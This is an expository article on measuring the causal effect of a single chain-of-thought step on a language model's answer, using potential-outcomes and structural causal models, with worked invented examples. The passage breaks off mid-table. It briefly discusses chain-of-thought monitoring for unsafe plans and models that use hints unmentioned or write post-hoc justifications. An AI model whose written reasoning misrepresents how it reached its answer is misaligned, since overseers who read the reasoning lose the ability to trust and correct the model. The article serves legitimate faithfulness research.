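# Measuring the causal effect of a single reasoning step on a language model's answer

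## Chains of thought, potential outcomes and interventions

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. It can be divided into steps, usually a sentence or a paragraph each, that read like pieces of working, such as an equation, a sum or a check of an earlier result. The causal effect of a step is the difference it makes to the answer. To measure it, a researcher compares the answers the model gives when the step is present with those it gives when something else replaces the step. The ideas behind this comparison come from statistics, mainly from Donald Rubin's potential-outcomes framework and Judea Pearl's structural causal models. Statisticians developed them to study the effects of things like drugs, schooling and job training.

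### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and hands the longer text back to the network. The loop runs until the output is complete, and the answer comes out of it in the same way as the reasoning did. For a question q, steps s₁ to sₙ and an answer a, the probability of the whole output is a product:

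P(s₁, …, sₙ, a | q) = P(s₁ | q) × P(s₂ | q, s₁) × … × P(a | q, s₁, …, sₙ)

The last factor leaves the effect of a step open. The model takes the question and the whole chain as input when it writes the answer, so any given step could affect the answer. But the formula also allows the answer to depend only on the question and the other steps.

Early language models wrote out a chain of thought only when prompted to. Horta Ribeiro's Princeton lecture *Potential Outcomes* (2026) discusses GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and had trained only to predict the next token. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on a set of problems. In one problem, a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The standard prompt ended with a cue for the number of blue golf balls. The other ended with "Let's think step by step", to get the model to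 write out its working before giving the number.

Newer models routinely write long chains of thought, and developers now read them to catch a model that is planning something unsafe. This only works if the text is related to how the model reaches its answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that give reasons to doubt that it is. In those studies, models used hints in a question without mentioning them, or already had their answer well before the end of the chain, so the remaining steps may be a justification written after the fact. The paper's True-Thinking Score measures how much a single step contributes to the answer. It builds on the average treatment effect, the standard quantity in both Rubin's and Pearl's frameworks.

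*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) sketches two causal structures for a reasoning step. In one, the computation behind the step shapes the later reasoning and, through it, the answer. In the other, the model writes the same step, but what came before it drives the later reasoning and the answer. Both structures can produce identical text, so reading the chain of thought can't distinguish them. Researchers can instead change a step and see whether the answer changes, but this can miss important steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that altered one step at a time in four ways, from deleting it to paraphrasing it. The chains were redundant enough that the model could recover the correct answer from other steps even when the altered step was important.

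So "does this step matter?" needs a more exact form than it first seems to.

### Potential outcomes

Jerzy Neyman introduced potential-outcome notation in 1923 for randomized experiments, and Rubin later extended it to observational studies, in which the researcher doesn't control who gets the treatment (Wang, Richardson and Robins, *Causal Inference*, 2025). Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974) recommends randomizing whenever possible, but describes carefully controlled data without randomization as a reasonable and often necessary substitute.

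The framework starts from units, the things a treatment can act on. Each unit has two potential outcomes, Y(1) under the treatment and Y(0) under the comparison condition. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stresses that an effect is always relative to another cause. For example, a drug has an effect only in comparison with a placebo, another drug or no treatment.

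In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model answers six different questions, one per run. The treatment is a checking step, a sentence or two in which the model goes back over its working. The outcome is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not.

| Run | Y(1), with check | Y(0), without | Individual effect | Check present? | Observed outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | +1 | no | 0 |
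| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | +1 | yes | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | −1 | yes | 0 |

Only someone who invents the data can fill in the middle columns, and a researcher sees only the last two. Run A had no check and came out wrong, and the data don't show whether a check would have made the answer correct. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the individual effect. In Holland's example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic program and takes a test at the end. Nobody can observe the score the same child would have got after the standard program.

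The usual alternative is to estimate the average effect instead of individual effects. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all units, which equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0). In the table, that is 4/6 − 3/6, or +1/6. Writing the ATE as a difference in means makes estimation possible, since some units can provide information about the mean of Y(1) and others about the mean of Y(0).

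The comparison depends heavily on which runs supply which potential outcome. The runs with a check (C, D and F) have a mean observed outcome of 1/3, and the runs without one (A, B and E) have a mean of 2/3. The difference is −1/3, which would suggest that checking hurts. Holland calls such a difference between the observed means of two groups the prima facie causal effect. It is an association, and here it has the opposite sign to the causal effect.

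Random assignment repairs this on average. There are twenty ways to pick three of the six runs for the check. Across those twenty experiments the difference in observed means goes from −1/3 to +2/3, so a single small experiment can mislead badly, but the mean of the twenty is exactly +1/6. In general, if a coin flip decides the treatment X, then X carries no information about a unit's potential outcomes. The treated units are a fair sample of everyone's Y(1), the untreated units are a fair sample of everyone's Y(0), and

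mean of Y among treated − mean of Y among untreated = ATE

up to sampling error, which shrinks as the groups grow.

### Structural causal models

Pearl's framework starts from the mechanism that produces the data. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) motivates it by noting that probability theory cannot express the fact that symptoms do not cause diseases. The joint distribution of disease and symptom is the same whichever one is the cause. An ordinary equation cannot express this fact either, because anyone can rearrange "symptom = β × disease + other factors" to put the disease on the left.

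A structural causal model therefore treats each equation as a one-way assignment. It has a set of variables, and for each variable a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. An arrow in the accompanying graph runs from each direct cause to its effect. For the checking step, let L be the difficulty of the question, X the presence of a check and Y the correctness of the answer:

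L = f_L(ε_L)
X = f_X(L, ε_X)
Y = f_Y(L, X, ε_Y)

The graph has arrows from L to X, from L to Y and from X to Y. An arrow allows for an influence, which may be weak or nil. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim because it rules out any direct influence. The graph has no arrow from Y to X, for instance, so the correctness of the final answer cannot affect whether the check was there.

Pearl's do-operator represents an intervention. To work out what happens under do(X=1), delete the function for X, write X = 1 in its place, and leave the other functions as they were. The model now describes a world in which every run has a check, whatever the difficulty of its question. The ATE is the difference between two such worlds:

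ATE = P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0))

The mean of an outcome that is 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1. P(Y=1 | X=1), without the do, is the share of correct answers among the original model's runs that happened to include a check. Pearl calls intervening to set X "doing" and conditioning on its observed value "seeing".

Rubin's framework takes the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) as given, while Pearl's derives them from the functions. In Pearl's framework, a unit's potential outcome under X = x is the value of Y after replacing the function for X with x and keeping the unit's own noise terms. Pearl considers this an advantage of the structural approach, and it is one if the functions are right, but it requires committing to a graph.

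### A confounded comparison, worked both ways

A confounder is something that influences both the treatment and the outcome, so that their observed association differs from the effect of intervening on the treatment. Horta Ribeiro gives the example of people who add "let's think step by step" mainly when a problem is hard, which would make the phrase look worse in a record of its use than it is. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training program, which looks better than it is because motivated people are more likely to enroll and also more likely to find work anyway.

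Suppose a model tends to check its work on hard questions. Of 1,000 runs, 500 are on easy questions and 500 on hard ones, and the record looks like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Question | Check present? | Runs | Correct | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | yes | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Easy | no | 400 | 320 | 0.80 |
| Hard | yes | 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Hard | no | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |

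Across easy and hard questions together, 290 of the 500 runs with a check are correct, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.58. Of the 500 runs without one, 340 are correct, so P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.68. Accuracy is therefore 10 percentage points lower with a check overall, but it is 10 points higher on easy questions and 30 points higher on hard ones. The pooled comparison is misleading because four fifths of the checked runs are on hard questions, compared with one fifth of the unchecked runs.

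In Rubin's framework, we correct the comparison by estimating the missing potential outcomes. We assume that, among questions of the same difficulty, whether a run contains a check is independent of whether it would have been correct with a check and whether it would have been correct without one. The 100 easy runs with a check are then representative of all 500 easy runs, so if every run had a check, 90 percent of the easy runs, or 450, would have been correct. Likewise, 50 percent of the 500 hard runs, or 250, would have been correct, for a total of 700 out of 1,000. The same reasoning gives 400 + 100 = 500 correct answers if no run had a check. The ATE is therefore 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20.

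In Pearl's framework one replaces the function for X. Difficulty keeps its distribution, half easy and half hard, because the intervention doesn't touch f_L. So

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70
P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50

and the ATE is +0.20 again. The observed share for the checked runs uses the same two success rates with different weights, 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.58. That is the whole difference between the two quantities. Seeing weights each success rate by how common the difficulty is *among runs with that treatment*, and doing weights it by how common the difficulty is among all runs.

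The agreement follows from Pearl's observation that P(Y=y | do(X=x)) is the probability that the potential outcome under x equals y. To find the effect on a single run, let ε_Y be a random number between 0 and 1, and let f_Y return a correct answer whenever ε_Y is below the success rate in the table. A hard run with ε_Y = 0.35 is then correct with a check, because 0.35 is below 0.50, and wrong without one, because 0.35 is above 0.20, so its individual effect is +1. The effect is the same for every hard run with ε_Y between 0.20 and 0.50 (30 percent of hard runs) and every easy run with ε_Y between 0.80 and 0.90 (10 percent of easy runs). All other runs have an effect of zero, so the average effect is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

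Both calculations assume that difficulty is the only confounder. If the model also checked less often on problems it had seen in training, and got those right anyway, the estimate of +0.20 would be wrong, and we could not detect the error from the table. As Pearl points out, every causal conclusion from observational data depends on some causal assumption that the data cannot test. An experiment depends much less on such assumptions. If a coin flip decides which runs get a check, this removes the arrow from L to X, along with the arrows into X from any confounders nobody thought of.

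### Trying both conditions on the same prefix

The question confounds the relationship between a reasoning step and the answer, because it influences both what the model writes at each step and the answer directly. Correlations between steps and answers are therefore a poor guide to the steps' effects. A researcher who can run the model can get much better evidence by intervening on a step and generating answers to the same question with and without it. A drug trial can't make this comparison for a single patient, who can't both take and not take the drug at the same time.

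Holland contrasts the fourth grader with a light switch. Someone who flicks the switch on and off will feel sure they know both potential outcomes for the same room, but Holland points out that this confidence rests on two assumptions. *Temporal stability* means that the response doesn't depend on when one tries a condition. *Causal transience* means that trying one condition doesn't change the room for the next try. Neither assumption is plausible when the unit is a child and the treatment is a year of arithmetic.

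If a language model's weights are fixed, it is very plausible that neither the timing of a run nor any earlier run affects its result. A researcher can save the prefix, meaning the question and all the text before the step, then continue it once with the original step and once with a replacement, and repeat this as often as the budget allows. The assumptions could fail if a company updates the model between the two runs, or if a memory feature carries text from one conversation into the next. Both conditions start from the same question and the same earlier steps, so difficulty and everything else about the prefix are equal by construction.

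Pearl's equations also apply more literally here than in most settings. Usually, the functions are a hypothesis about nature and the noise represents unknown influences. For a chain of thought, the function that turns a prefix into the next step is the network together with the sampling program, and the noise is the program's random draws. To carry out do(step = s′), a researcher inserts s′ where the model's own step would have gone and has the same network continue from there.

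The remaining difficulty is that sampling is random. Holland remarks that a single flick of the switch would prove little if the light had been going on and off by itself, and the same is true of a single intervention on a model that samples its tokens. Horta Ribeiro handles this by defining the unit as a pair consisting of a problem and a run. The effect for one problem on one run still can't be measured, because each run happens under only one condition, but a researcher can estimate the problem's average effect over runs. Giving each problem the same number of runs in both conditions serves the same purpose as assigning runs by coin flip, because a run's number is an arbitrary label unrelated to how the run would turn out.

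In the juggler example, suppose the model has written that half of 16 is 8, so there are 8 golf balls. A researcher changes the 8s to 6s and runs each version to the end 100 times. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, 4, in 80 runs with the original step and in 60 with the altered one, where it has returned to the question and corrected the error. The estimated effect of the original step, relative to this particular alteration, is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. The standard error is about 0.06, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.08 to 0.32. More runs would narrow the interval. This is an effect for one step in one chain, whereas a patient can usually learn only the average effect on other people from a drug trial. Holland warns that such an average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about.

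Even unlimited runs would not fully determine a step's effect on a single run. If the model answers correctly in 80 percent of runs with the step and 60 percent without it, the step might turn 20 percent of runs from wrong to right and never do harm, or it might turn 40 percent from wrong to right and another 20 percent from right to wrong. Reusing the same random draws in both versions doesn't really decide between these, because once the texts differ, so do the probabilities, and which draws correspond depends partly on how someone wrote the sampling program. Always taking the most probable token would remove the randomness, but the result would then describe the model under that rule, not as people usually run it.

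Wang and colleagues use a textbook example of a bet to distinguish the two kinds of question. A person who would win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly calls heads and loses. On average, calling heads has no advantage over calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But given how this flip landed, the choice cost $10,000. Rerunning a model from a saved prefix answers the first kind of question, about how a step changes the probability of an answer. Whether the step produced the answer in a particular transcript is the second kind of question, and answering it requires further assumptions about how the two potential outcomes are jointly distributed.

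## Stating which effect is meant: unit, treatment, comparison and outcome

A researcher who reruns a model from a saved prefix still has to choose what to replace, what to put in its place, which answer to track, and what to do with the text after the change. Different choices can give very different measured effects for the same chain.

### The whole chain as the treatment

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, applied the ATE to the chain of thought as a whole. They divided each output into three variables: the instruction Z, which includes the question, the chain X and the answer Y. They wrote the effect of the chain as

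ATE = E(Y | do(X)) − E(Y)

where E stands for the mean and Y is 1 if the answer is correct. The second term is the model's accuracy with the chain it wrote itself, so the comparison condition is the model's own chain and not the absence of a chain. For the first term, they gave the model a different chain and had it answer from that. A "golden" chain was correct working that came with the dataset. A "random" chain was the model's own chain with random digits in place of the numbers or, for logic problems, with the last third of the statements negated.

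These are the accuracies of GPT-3.5, in a version from June 2023:

| Task | Own chain | Golden chain | Random chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 0.742 | 1.000 | 0.018 |
| Addition | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.764 |

Random chains cut accuracy by 0.724 on the word problems but by only 0.018 on addition, probably because GPT-3.5 could add without a chain. It got about 96 percent of the sums right when asked for the answer alone, and in 65 percent of its addition runs it gave a correct answer after a wrong chain.

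The models always took the most probable token, so each question has one answer per chain and the answers come in pairs. Bao and colleagues tested the differences with McNemar's test for paired answers. It ignores questions where both answers are right or both are wrong, and checks whether the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right differ in number by more than chance would explain. On 500 addition problems, a drop of 0.018 is nine fewer correct answers. If the random chains had turned nine right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, the difference would have been significant at the 0.01 level they used. It wasn't, so the random chains must also have turned some wrong answers right, and the small average drop combines effects in both directions.

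The effect of the chain in these data also depends on which chain replaces the model's own. On the word problems, it is +0.258 with one replacement and −0.724 with another. For GPT-4 on the same task, random chains lowered accuracy by 0.016, which was not significant, and golden chains raised it by a significant 0.052.

In a second experiment, Bao and colleagues kept the chain fixed and changed the instruction, either by paraphrasing it or by adding a misleading hint about the answer. The two tests together assign each pair of a model and a task to one of four causal graphs:

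| Graph | Does the chain affect the answer? | Does the instruction affect it directly? | Pairs (of 24) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal chain | yes | no | 4 |
| Common cause | no | yes | 5 |
| Full connection | yes | yes | 10 |
| Isolation | no | no | 5 |

The isolation and common-cause graphs both omit the arrow from chain to answer, and a non-significant test is weak support for omitting it. For Llama 2 70B, a random chain changed accuracy by −0.025 on a logic dataset with 600 questions, which counted as an effect, while a larger change of −0.044 on another dataset with 204 questions did not count. The choice of graph therefore depends partly on how many questions each dataset had.

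### A graph with an arrow for every pair of steps

To study single steps, one replaces X with the steps s₁ to sₙ and gives each step, and the answer, an equation of its own:

sᵢ = fᵢ(q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, εᵢ)
a = f_a(q, s₁, …, sₙ, ε_a)

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) uses equations of this kind. Its experiments replace one step with a version that contradicts the original, then have the model regenerate all the later steps.

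The graph for a chain of three steps has ten arrows: four from the question, three between steps, and three from the steps to the answer. Step 1 can affect the answer along four routes: directly, through step 2, through step 3, or through step 2 and then step 3. Each additional step doubles this number. The three effects below differ in which of these routes the experiment leaves open.

Let c be the context (the steps before the one under test), s the original step, s′ the perturbed step that replaces it in the comparison, and y the answer whose probability the researcher tracks.

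For the **early-exit effect**, the researcher cuts the chain off right after the step and adds a cue that makes the model answer at once. Zhao and colleagues use the words "The final result is". The effect is

P(y | q, c, s, cue) − P(y | q, c, s′, cue)

No later steps exist here, so only the straight route from the step to the answer is open.

For the **total effect**, the model writes the rest of the chain anew in both conditions. With r standing for a possible continuation, the effect is

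Σᵣ P(r | q, c, s) P(y | q, c, s, r) − Σᵣ P(r | q, c, s′) P(y | q, c, s′, r)

Every route is open. Changing the step changes which continuations are likely, and may also change the answer that follows a given continuation.

For the **direct effect**, the researcher keeps the later steps of the original chain, ℓ, word for word in both conditions:

P(y | q, c, s, ℓ) − P(y | q, c, s′, ℓ)

This closes all routes through later steps, because those steps can no longer respond to the change.

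The distinction between total and direct effects is much older than language models. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The total effect of the drug includes any effect of the additional aspirin. The direct effect is the difference the drug makes when aspirin intake stays the same.

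A researcher can keep the aspirin dose the same in two ways. For a *controlled* direct effect, the researcher picks one dose for everybody. For a *natural* direct effect, each patient stays on the dose they would take in the reference condition, which here is no drug. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because they would take no aspirin without the drug, but their controlled direct effect is not zero if the researcher sets an aspirin dose above zero. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces controlled direct effects to a 1986 paper by Robins on treatments that follow one another in time, as reasoning steps do.

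Natural direct effects are hard to measure in people because one would have to see the same patient in both conditions. They are easier to measure in a chain of thought because the transcript records what the model wrote after the original step. Keeping that text, ℓ, fixed gives the controlled direct effect at ℓ and, for that run, the natural direct effect too. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) defines the direct effect of an AI agent's step in this way. The result is specific to ℓ, so the step's direct effect could be different if the model had happened to continue differently after the same step.

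A "direct effect" can also be the effect of the question rather than of a step. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treats the entire chain as the intermediate variable, so the direct effect is how much the answer changes when the question changes and the chain stays fixed.

### The three effects in one small chain

In this invented example, the question is how many pens there are in 3 boxes of 4 pens plus 5 loose pens. The model writes:

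1. 3 × 4 = 12
2. 12 + 5 = 17
3. Check: 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 17

A researcher changes step 1 to "3 × 4 = 14" and tracks the probability of the answer 17.

| Effect of step 1 | P(17) with original step | P(17) with perturbed step | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early-exit | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Direct | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

At early exit, the model must answer immediately after the first product, without writing out the addition, so it often gets the answer wrong even with the original step. With the perturbed step, it still answers 17 a quarter of the time, presumably by working from the question.

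When the model rewrites the later steps, the error can spread to them. Suppose that after "3 × 4 = 14" the model corrects the product right away in 40 percent of runs, and all of those runs end at 17. In the other 60 percent it writes "14 + 5 = 19", and in a third of those runs the check corrects the answer to 17. The probability of 17 is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.60.

When the later steps are held fixed, the text after the false product still reads "12 + 5 = 17", followed by a check that also gives 17. The model can take the answer from there, so step 1 has little effect on the answer.

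So step 1 has a large total effect and almost no direct effect. The total effect measures whether the answer would have been different if the model had made a mistake in step 1, while the direct effect measures whether the model still uses the text of step 1 when it writes the answer. A small direct effect is little reassurance to someone who reads reasoning chains to catch unsafe plans, because a plan may have affected the answer through the later steps that carried it out.

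Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives 0.37, which is only approximately the effect that passes through steps 2 and 3. The two effects have different baselines, since 0.99 is an average over many continuations and 0.98 comes from a single one. Mahale makes the subtraction exact by using a total effect that reuses the random draws of the original run, so that both effects start from the same observed outcome. But the remainder is then indirect by definition, and nobody has measured it separately.

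The early-exit effect concerns a different outcome from the other two effects, the answer the model would give at that moment, so it isn't a quick way to estimate either of them. For the last step of a chain, the three effects are equal if the model must answer straight afterwards and the cue makes no difference. For earlier steps, any of them can be larger or smaller than the others. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) describe one way this happens. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation that the model always writes late in the chain. Before that calculation, the early-exit answer is usually wrong whatever the earlier steps contain, so a planning step that led to the calculation will seem to have no effect. In their data, from 20 chains by one 14-billion-parameter model, calculations had the largest effects on early-exit answers, but plans and expressions of doubt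 had larger effects than calculations when the model generated the later steps again.

The scale of the outcome also matters. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete a step, keep the later text, and measure the change in the log probability of that text. In the pens example, the total effect is more than twice the early-exit effect on the probability scale (0.39 against 0.15), but the two are almost equal on the log scale, at ln(0.99/0.60) = 0.50 and ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. Neither scale is wrong, but the choice can change how steps rank. Bogdan and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible answers at once. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a step made a particular answer more or less likely.

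### Compared with what?

"3 × 4 = 14" is one possible replacement for step 1. Zhao and colleagues change numbers by between 1 and 3 in either direction, and delete steps that contain no numbers. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compare a step with whatever the model would typically have written in its place. They borrow the idea of an *advantage* from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training models by reward:

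A = Q − V

Q is the probability of reaching the tracked answer when the model continues after the original step. V is the same probability when the model continues from just before that step and may write the same step, a similar one or something else. In both cases the model writes the later steps anew, so comparing Q with V gives a total effect with an unusual comparison condition.

The choice of comparison can change the measured effect by a factor of twenty. Suppose the model in the pens example writes a correct first product in 95 percent of runs and "3 × 4 = 14" in the other 5 percent. Then V = 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9705, and the advantage of the correct step is 0.99 − 0.9705, or about 0.02. The effect was 0.39 when the comparison was the error alone. The advantage is small because the model would nearly always have written an equivalent step. The advantage measures how much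 this step improved on the model's expected performance, while a comparison with an error measures how much the answer depends on getting the step right.

An actual chain by a small model on a competition geometry problem had steps of both kinds. Du and colleagues found that one step, in which the model suggested checking the problem setup again, did not change the probability of its eventual answer. In a later step, worded much like the first, the model suspected an error in the coordinates of one point. There was a sign error, and this step raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent.

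Both sides of the comparison also have to be of the same kind. Mahale uses a toy agent to show what goes wrong when they are not. The agent first flips a coin that has no influence on anything. A lookup then returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a tool call copies that result with probability 0.9 and inverts it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the lookup and the tool call. In the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

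One way to define the total effect of a step is to redraw it and everything after it, then subtract the recorded run's outcome from the new average outcome. Redrawing the coin also redraws the lookup, which comes after it. The average outcome is then 0.5, and subtracting the recorded outcome of 1 gives the useless coin an apparent effect of −0.5. The lookup, which decides the outcome, has the same effect. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal in every run of this agent, so more data would not help tell the steps apart.

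The formula for the total effect given above doesn't have this problem, because it averages over new continuations on both sides. Heads and tails both give an average outcome of 0.5, so the effect of the coin is zero. A lookup of 1 gives 0.95 and a lookup of 0 gives 0.05, so the effect of the lookup is 0.90. If the 1 is instead compared with a redrawn lookup, as in Du and colleagues' advantage, its effect is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45.

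### The reference answer or the correct answer

Bao and colleagues track the correct answer, so a step's effect is its contribution to solving the problem. Zhao and colleagues track the *reference answer*, which is the one the model gives after its full, unaltered chain, whether right or wrong. A step's effect is then its contribution to the answer the model actually gave. This is the relevant effect for faithfulness, meaning whether the chain reflects how the model reached its answer. Du and colleagues describe both options.

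When the reference answer is correct, the two outcomes are the same. When it is wrong, they can disagree completely. Suppose that in another invented run the model writes "3 × 4 = 14" by itself and concludes that there are 19 pens. A researcher changes the 14 to 15, and the model now usually concludes that there are 20:

| Step 1 | P(17), correct | P(19), reference | P(20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
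| 3 × 4 = 14 (original) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 3 × 4 = 15 (perturbed) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.84 |

The effect on the correct answer is zero, but the effect on the reference answer is 0.82, so the model used the step. Measuring only accuracy would miss this.

Researchers can also track reference answers to study how models arrive at mistakes. Du and colleagues did this with small Qwen3 models, looking for incorrect responses in which the model was likely to reach the same wrong answer from the first step onwards. These made up only 1 to 3 percent of incorrect responses without the models' long "thinking" mode, and about 12 percent for the one model tested with it.

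If the comparison is the model's own typical continuation, the reference answer has a convenient property. The Q of one step is the V of the next, so when one adds up the advantages along a chain, everything cancels except the two ends. By the end of the chain the probability of the reference answer is close to 1, so

sum of all advantages ≈ 1 − P(reference answer before the first step)

If a model reaches the same answer in 97 percent of runs that start from the question alone, the advantages of all the steps in its chain add up to only 0.03. Most steps in a chain on an easy question will therefore have tiny advantages, however carefully the model reasons.

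This affects how to read another of Du and colleagues' results, which tracks the correct answer. With thinking mode on, that answer was likely from the first step in 61 percent of responses, up from 24 percent. They conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But their estimates come from runs in which the model goes on to write a full chain, so a high probability at the start could also mean that the model reliably works out the answer along the way. Early-exit answers taken at the same point would help separate the two explanations, since they leave no room for further reasoning.

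### What the average ranges over

The word "average" in the average treatment effect can refer to at least three different things here.

One is the perturbation. If the offset can be 1 to 3 in either direction, the 12 in step 1 can become 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 or 15. A researcher who draws one of these at random gets the effect relative to that number. Averaging over all six gives the effect relative to a small numerical error in general, which is usually closer to what the researcher wants to measure.

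A total effect also depends on the continuation, so the model has to write the later steps many times, and the result is a mean over those runs. Bogdan and colleagues use 100 runs per sentence, and Du and colleagues use 50 per step. Early-exit and direct effects don't need repeated runs, because the network computes the probabilities of the answer's tokens directly. For a direct effect, the later text is already there.

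The third option is to average over problems. Bao and colleagues averaged over hundreds of questions, so their ATE describes a model on a dataset. This is closest to the usual meaning of the term in medicine or economics, where the average is over a population of people. A score for one step in one chain does not average over problems.

Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, describes a quantity between the individual effect and the ATE, the *conditional average effect*:

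E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

This is the average over all units with the same observed characteristics x.

For a reasoning step, x can include the model, the question, the context and the exact wording of both versions of the step. If x includes all of these, the effect is averaged only over the sampling program's random draws. Zhao and colleagues call their quantity a context-based ATE, but for a single step in a single chain it is a conditional average effect with an extremely narrow condition. It describes the effect of that step and may not hold for any other. The treatment "3 × 4 = 14", for example, can't even be applied to most other questions. Estimating a population average for steps requires a treatment that makes sense across many chains, such as "change one number in a calculation" or "remove a check", and a sample of chains to apply it to.

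A conditional average can still differ from the individual effects behind it. In one of Vegetabile's examples, the individual effect is 1 + x + z, where a researcher observes x but not z. For a certain correlation between x and z, the conditional average effect is 1 at every value of x, but z varies so much that the effect is negative for about 36 percent of individuals. A researcher who saw only the conditional averages could wrongly conclude that the treatment helps everyone equally.

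When a language model's whole prefix is fixed, the sampling noise serves as z, so an individual effect requires a rule for carrying one run's random draws over to the changed text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) both use the Gumbel-max method, in which the program adds a random number to each token's log probability and picks the token with the highest sum. Keeping the random numbers and recomputing the probabilities after an intervention shows what the same run would have produced. Under this rule, the rerun never switches to a token that the change made less likely relative to the original one. This requirement seems reasonable, but no experiment on the model could confirm it. Mahale found that the agreement between matched runs collapses if the program sorts its vocabulary by probability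 before it draws.

Even with a rule in place, an individual effect of zero is hard to interpret. In about one in ten runs of Mahale's toy agent, the tool call inverts the lookup. Changing the lookup from 1 to 0 in such a run changes the tool call from 0 to 1, and the outcome stays at 0.5. The lookup's total effect is therefore zero, although it affects the outcome both directly and through the tool call. With the tool call fixed at its recorded value, the lookup's direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25.

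## The assumptions that make the difference a causal effect

The formulas for the early-exit, total and direct effects subtract one conditional probability, such as P(y | q, c, s′), from another, without a do-operator. Conditional probabilities normally describe associations, but they equal the interventional probabilities when a language model continues from a fixed prefix.

### Why seeing equals doing on a fixed prefix

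The proof relies on two features of the causal model in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. First, the sampling program's noise terms are independent of each other and of the prompt. Second, only the text passes from one token to the next, so the paper calls such models "stateless".

Let h be the prefix, meaning the question and all earlier steps. Grouping the tokens of the next step into S and the eventual answer into Y gives

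S = f_S(h, U_S)
Y = f_Y(h, S, U_Y)

where U_S and U_Y are independent noise. The intervention do(S = s′) deletes the first equation and puts s′ into the second, so

P(Y = y | h, do(S = s′)) = P(f_Y(h, s′, U_Y) = y)

Now suppose a researcher waits for runs in which the model writes s′ by itself. Among those runs,

P(Y = y | h, S = s′) = P(f_Y(h, s′, U_Y) = y | f_S(h, U_S) = s′)

With h fixed, the condition on the right concerns only U_S. Because U_Y is independent of U_S, the condition carries no information about U_Y and we can drop it. Therefore

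P(Y = y | h, do(S = s′)) = P(Y = y | h, S = s′)

A researcher who pastes in s′ and lets the model continue is sampling from the interventional distribution. The researcher doesn't need to adjust for difficulty, because everything that influenced the model's choice of step is either in h, which is the same in both conditions, or in U_S, which affects nothing else.

The proof treats the model as a machine and holds however the model uses the step. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) warns that a sequence model that chooses actions can mistake its own actions for evidence about the task when hidden factors confound the actions and observations. Something similar could happen with an inserted step. In human writing, "3 × 4 = 14" suggests a careless author, so a model that has learned from such writing might continue with more mistakes. The resulting fall in the probability of the right answer is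 a causal effect of the inserted text, but part of it comes from what the text suggests about its author and only part from the number 14.

### Where the equality fails

The equality requires h to contain everything that influences both the step and the answer. Suppose a researcher works from logs that leave out the system prompt, and in half of the runs that prompt hinted at option B. The model writes "Option B fits best" in 80 percent of hinted runs and 20 percent of the others. This is how often it then answers B (with invented numbers):

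| Run | With the step | Without it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinted | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Not hinted | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

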